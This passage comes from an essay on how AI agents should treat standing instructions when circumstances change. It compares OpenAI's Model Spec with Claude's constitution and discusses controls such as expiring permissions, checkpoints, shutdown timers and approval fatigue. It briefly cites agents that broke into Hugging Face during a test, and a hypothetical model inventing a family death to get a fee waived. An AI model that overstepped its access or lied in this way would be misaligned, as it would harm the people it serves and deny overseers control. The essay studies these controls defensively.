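None of these experiments reproduces frustration of purpose, where the task is still possible but pointless. In IntentFlux and DynaRev, the user says what to do instead. In the calendar and tool-name experiments, the goal is as worthwhile as before and only the method has changed. The healthcare scenarios come closer, but the problem that arises also blocks the original task.

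Researchers could build a suitable test without much difficulty. They would give an agent the January instruction for the Lyon conference, access to the firm's email, and working accounts with the coach company and the printer. In August, an email between two employees would mention that the conference is moving online, while the coach company would still be taking orders. The researchers would record whether the agent reads the email, whether it recognizes that the coaches are no longer needed, and whether it then places the order, drops it, or holds it and asks.

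The test would need other versions, because an agent that stops at any mention of a change would pass this one. In one version, the email could be about a different conference, so the agent should order the coaches as usual. In another, forty employees could still be having dinner in the hall that evening, so the agent should hold off on ordering the coaches but keep the hall booked.

Researchers could also vary how many coach orders the agent has already placed. The calendar results suggest that an agent that has placed ten successful orders would be less likely to check the email than one placing its first. But this is a guess, because a changed field name is much easier to miss than a conference that nobody will attend in person.

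## What developers tell their models to do: OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution

An agent that reads in August that the Lyon conference is moving online could order the coaches anyway, decide not to order them, or hold the order and ask. What it does depends partly on how its developer trained it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each publish a description of how they want their models to behave and use it in training. Both documents contain guidance that applies to changed circumstances, though neither has a chapter on them.

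The 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out detailed rules for agents. OpenAI added the main rules that September, as its models moved beyond chat, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The newest edition came out on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". On 21 January 2026, Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* reported on the other document, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*.

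Both documents describe how the developers want their models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

### Ranks and judgment

OpenAI ranks instructions by their source. Its own fixed rules come first, followed by its adjustable rules, the product developer's instructions, the user's instructions and, last, default guidelines. Web pages, emails and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher-ranked source grants it.

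Anthropic relies more on judgment because "rules often fail to anticipate every situation". It still prefers firm rules where mistakes would be severe, where the model's judgment may be unreliable, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. American courts have similarly used judgment in some cases and firm rules in others. The judges in *Engle* looked for what the Siegels probably wanted, while the Supreme Court told DuPont's benefits office to follow the form. By this reasoning, an agent should use judgment about the conference menu and follow a strict rule about new bank details.

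### When a later message replaces an earlier one

In the 2025 edition of the Model Spec, a later message supersedes an earlier instruction of the same rank if it contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant, for example "by changing the context of the request". If the firm asks for six coaches in June and four in July, the agent should order four. If the firm then writes in August, "We're going online, please find a streaming service," the order for coaches becomes irrelevant, even though the message doesn't mention them. Irrelevance is the part of the rule closest to frustration of purpose.

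When it is hard to tell whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants the model to assume that the earlier context still matters if that is plausible, using common-sense cues such as the time between messages. This default suits a standing instruction, since someone who asks about hotel prices in March has not withdrawn the catering order. But it sets no date for an old instruction to lapse if nobody sends another message. An instruction can also disappear when a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process, because the software cuts part of it, and the user may not know which part. The software prioritises the newest and most relevant text, but the agent could still lose a spending limit from January and keep the instruction to book.

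An agent often learns of a change from something other than a message from the user. If two employees mention the event's move online in an email to each other, the email has no authority to supersede the January instruction, but the agent can still treat it as evidence. Under OpenAI's rules, an instruction does not apply if the model suspects that the instruction is mistaken, and the model should ask for confirmation before doing anything costly. A clarification in October 2025 also lets models treat some tool output as having implicit authority, if that fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. The email is therefore a good reason to hold the coach order but a poor reason to cancel the hall.

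The ranking depends on roles, not on seniority inside a firm. If the IT department put the 90,000-euro limit in the developer's instructions, nobody writing as a user can raise it. If the limit is in an ordinary user message, a trainee with access to the same account could replace it by typing a new figure. A firm that wants its limits to hold has to put them where only authorised people can edit them.

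In a 2026 edition example about people who want to bind themselves, a user has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate cake. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the model should ask once whether the user wants to make an exception, then place the order if they confirm. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model should not ask. The old instruction might cover the cupcakes as worded, but it was not meant to prevent that kind of order.

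The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this, so that undoing the rule takes real effort. He has a point about sweets, because the rule was meant to restrain the same person who is now asking for cake. Adelbert Claflin could not get his inheritance early by asking for it, but the rule was his father's, and his father was dead. Someone who made a rule and is alive to change their mind has a much stronger claim to be obeyed, and the model cannot reliably predict which of the two decisions the user will regret.

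### Letter, spirit and final goals

OpenAI tells its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. But a model should never pursue goals in ways the instructions do not directly state or logically require. For example, it may advise a user on a quarrel with a colleague, but it must not write to the colleague on its own initiative. If an agent cannot tell what the user wants, it should keep the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding low.

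The 2026 edition adds a fuller explanation, which thezvi quotes at length. If a model follows instructions only literally, it fails in cases people did not anticipate, but if it privately decides what someone "really" wants, it replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI therefore says the model may raise a consequence the user has overlooked, but may not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has already made. Arbel and Hoffman take much the same view of a model's predictions in court.

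Anthropic divides what a person wants into several parts. One is their immediate desires, the specific outcomes they ask for, which Claude should interpret "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want new arguments, so rewriting the content would be too liberal.

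Final goals are the reasons behind the request. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. Background desiderata are standards people might not mention even if asked about their goals, such as staying in the programming language they are already using. Claude should look for the most plausible reading of what the person wants without assuming too much, and should ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous.

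In the coach order, the immediate desire is for coaches, and the final goal is to get 300 guests to the hall. A background standard might be that the coaches can take wheelchairs. When the conference goes online, the agent could still order the coaches, but the final goal no longer applies because the guests don't need to get to the hall. Ordering the coaches anyway would be too literal, and spending the money on a film crew for the online event would be too liberal.

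These categories help with noticing that an instruction no longer serves its purpose, but less with choosing between possible goals. The Barnes trustees and their critics could have accepted that final goals matter and still disagreed about whether keeping the collection in Lower Merion was part of Barnes's final goal.

### An agreed scope

For tasks with many steps, OpenAI requires the model and the user to share a clear scope of autonomy. The scope covers the sub-goals the model may pursue, the side effects it may cause (including time and money spent), and when it must pause for approval. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form that software can check, with fields for the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost. In its example, a user wants a business trip to London in March. The model proposes a hotel near Canary Wharf, a total budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish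 the bookings, then waits for the user's approval.

The model must then stay within the scope even if going beyond it seems best for the user. If it cannot finish the task within the limits, it reports this and asks for wider ones. Clubic confirms that the 2026 edition keeps the London example and is just as strict. So when the Lyon caterer cancels at night, the agent would have to let the second caterer's offer expire if nobody answered, although the old treatise on factors might have allowed it to accept.

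This drawback grows with the stakes. The rule is still defensible, because an agent that may exceed its limits in an emergency has to decide for itself what counts as one, and a fraudster can easily make one up. The firm can also write the exception into the scope beforehand, for instance by allowing 2,000 euros for emergencies at night.

In another example from the new edition, a user asks the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by whatever means it can, but the airline turns out to make exceptions only for bereaved passengers. Clubic reports that the model may not invent a death in the family and must admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. The broad wording of the request does not cover lying, much as Henry's unconditional promise to pay for the flat did not cover a day without a procession.

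Within the agreed scope, OpenAI wants each action to be no broader than the goal requires, and it prefers actions the model can undo itself. Before an irreversible step, the model might make a backup, do a dry run or write down how to reverse what it has done. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. For the Lyon agent, this favours booking a coach with free cancellation, even if it costs slightly more.

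In 2026 OpenAI moved this section from the fixed rules to the level that users can override. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that the section now gives clearer guidance on authorization and trade-offs. thezvi regrets the move but cites a Claude model's assessment that it changes little in practice, given what users could already do. The move may matter to a firm whose employees are the users, because an employee tired of questions can now explicitly switch off a protection that the employer would have wanted to keep.

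### Work that goes on without anyone watching

Claude's constitution acknowledges that an agent working for weeks can lose a lot of time if it waits for a person whenever it is unsure, and it asks Claude to look for ways to avoid this. For example, Claude might send someone a question and continue with other work until the answer comes, or make its choices visible and easy to reverse. The constitution asks Claude to be most careful about destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when nobody is checking each step. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action.

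If the Lyon agent is unsure in May whether to order fish or chicken, it can ask, keep comparing printers, and reserve whichever menu the caterer will let it change later. But if it has a question the night before it is due to pay a non-refundable deposit for the hall, it should wait for an answer before paying.

Anthropic also says that if Claude notices that no human seems to be aware that a process is still running, it may bring the work to an orderly close, or at least get someone's attention before continuing. This would apply to an agent that is still checking for French rail strikes in November, two months after the conference. It could also apply to an agent whose weekly reports have gone unopened since June, though the recipient may still know about the reports and find them too dull to read.

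The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec addresses the same danger by requiring every scope to contain a "shutdown timer", after which the model stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. Any sub-agents it uses must work under the same scope and obey a request to stop. The timer works even if the agent hasn't noticed a change, which is a large advantage because agents in the calendar experiment often missed changes they could have seen. Anthropic's approach can end a pointless task weeks before a timer would and can keep a useful one going past an arbitrary date, but a firm has no reason to choose only one of the two.

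### The four responses compared

Both developers want a model to keep working through small uncertainties. OpenAI's approach is to fix the limits beforehand and presume that earlier context still applies, while Anthropic has Claude continue with any work the open question doesn't affect. Neither developer gives a test for how much more expensive or less useful a task can become, within its limits, before the agent should doubt the instruction. For example, if coaches cost three times the usual price but still fit the budget, the agent has to judge whether the firm would still want them.

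Both documents also give the model reasons to stop. Those in OpenAI's Model Spec include an expired scope, a withdrawn instruction and a human order to halt. The new edition, as thezvi describes it, requires the model to support attempts to correct it or shut it down. Claude's constitution adds bringing work to an orderly close. But neither document has an equivalent of the 1943 Act on frustrated contracts, which divides the money after a contract has ended. OpenAI's advice to record each action and how to reverse it helps someone else clear up, but it doesn't determine whether the firm should pay the caterer for lunches that are no longer needed.

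The Model Spec and Claude's constitution differ most on how a model may adapt when circumstances change. The Model Spec lets a model make reasonable assumptions within its scope, provided they would be acceptable in every plausible case, and forbids it to act outside that scope. Claude's constitution leaves more to Claude's interpretation of the person's goals. Neither document ranks substitutes as cy-près does, so a model that cannot spend the visa money on visas gets no direct guidance on whether air fares or a sound system is closer to the original purpose.

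Both documents cover asking in more detail than any other response, but they leave gaps about who should answer. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, a wider scope needs approval from the "original user or developer". The rule does not identify a successor if the employee who typed the January instruction left the firm in June, whereas a trust or a company has procedures for replacing the people in charge. Neither document has a full counterpart to the law's emergency authority for an agent who has tried and failed to contact the principal. They also contain nothing like the duty to renegotiate, which would matter if the coach company, rather than the firm, asked for new terms.

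### How a permission goes stale

CNA links the interest in OpenAI's new text to the agents that, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model may misread its instructions or ignore them, so firms also need controls that work when the model's judgment fails, such as a payment card that stops working on a set date.

These controls deal with authorization decay, in which a permission that was valid when given becomes stale, excessive or unclear as a task goes on. The Lyon agent's permission to order coaches becomes stale when the conference goes online. Its access to every guest's passport details becomes excessive once it has sent the visa letters. After four revisions by three employees, it may be unclear whether the 90,000 euros cover the streaming service.

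A time limit is the simplest remedy. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky recommends that network operators give agents credentials that expire at the end of a maintenance window, and make any delegated task inherit the same limits. Choosing the length is difficult. If a change is equally likely at any moment and is discovered only at renewal, the permission stays in force after the change for half the renewal period on average. With monthly renewals, the Lyon agent would act on an outdated permission for about fifteen days, and with weekly ones for three and a half. But weekly renewals would require about 35 requests between January and September instead of eight. A permission can also expire at a bad moment, such as the day the firm's event insurance falls due.

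Use limits restrict how often an agent can use a permission or how much it can spend. A card might work once, only at the coach company, and for no more than 12,000 euros. This caps the loss from a mistake whatever its cause, but the one payment it allows may still be a mistake. A limit is also easy to misread as an instruction. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* warns that a $100 budget for a coffee maker is not permission to buy one, and that approval of one email does not cover the next.

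At a checkpoint, software or a person confirms that the permission still holds before a particular step. Checkpoints are best placed just before a commitment becomes hard to undo, such as on the last day for cancelling the hall without a fee. The check should come immediately before the action, because the facts can change between the two. In the calendar experiment, reminders also worked best at that point.

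A system can also withdraw a permission when a specified event occurs. For example, the agent could lose its permission to order coaches within seconds of an employee changing the conference's status to "online" in the firm's calendar. This is faster than any renewal, but it has the same weakness as a force majeure clause, because someone has to think of the event in advance and connect it to the permission. A broader trigger, such as any edit to the calendar entry, would catch more changes but would also halt the work whenever someone corrected a spelling mistake.

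Withdrawing an agent's permission may not stop everything it has started. Tsipursky proposes a drill in which an employee gives a test agent several harmless changes to make, including a message to a supplier and an account update waiting in a queue, and withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions and delegated tasks stopped. The Lyon firm would mainly need to check for a bank transfer that the agent scheduled in June for September, because the bank will probably send it even if the agent can no longer log in.

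### The cost of asking too often

All these controls can generate requests for approval, and people get used to approving them. OpenAI warns that a scope that requires confirmation for trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". A manager who has approved fifty harmless requests has learned that reading them makes no difference, so she may approve a harmful one without reading it. Repeated success had a similar effect on the agents that stopped checking the calendar's documentation.

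Suppose the Lyon agent sends the events manager sixty requests a week, and one of them matters. She reads ten, chosen roughly at random, and approves the rest unread, so she catches the important one about one time in six. If the agent sends only six, and she reads them all, she will catch it far more often, even if the agent includes it only 80 per cent of the time. The main risk is that the agent will leave it out, given how models did on unusual contracts. A firm can reduce that risk by requiring approval for certain kinds of action, such as new payees and non-refundable deposits, whether or not the agent would have flagged them.

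An approval given without reading the request may be worse than no approval, because it leaves a record that somebody agreed. A manager who clicks "approve" on "Confirm coach booking?" has not decided that the conference still needs coaches, just as Mary Anton had not decided to disinherit Gretchen.

A better request would include what has changed since January, for example: "You planned for 300 guests, but only 180 have registered. Should I book four coaches instead of six? I can change the number free of charge until Friday."
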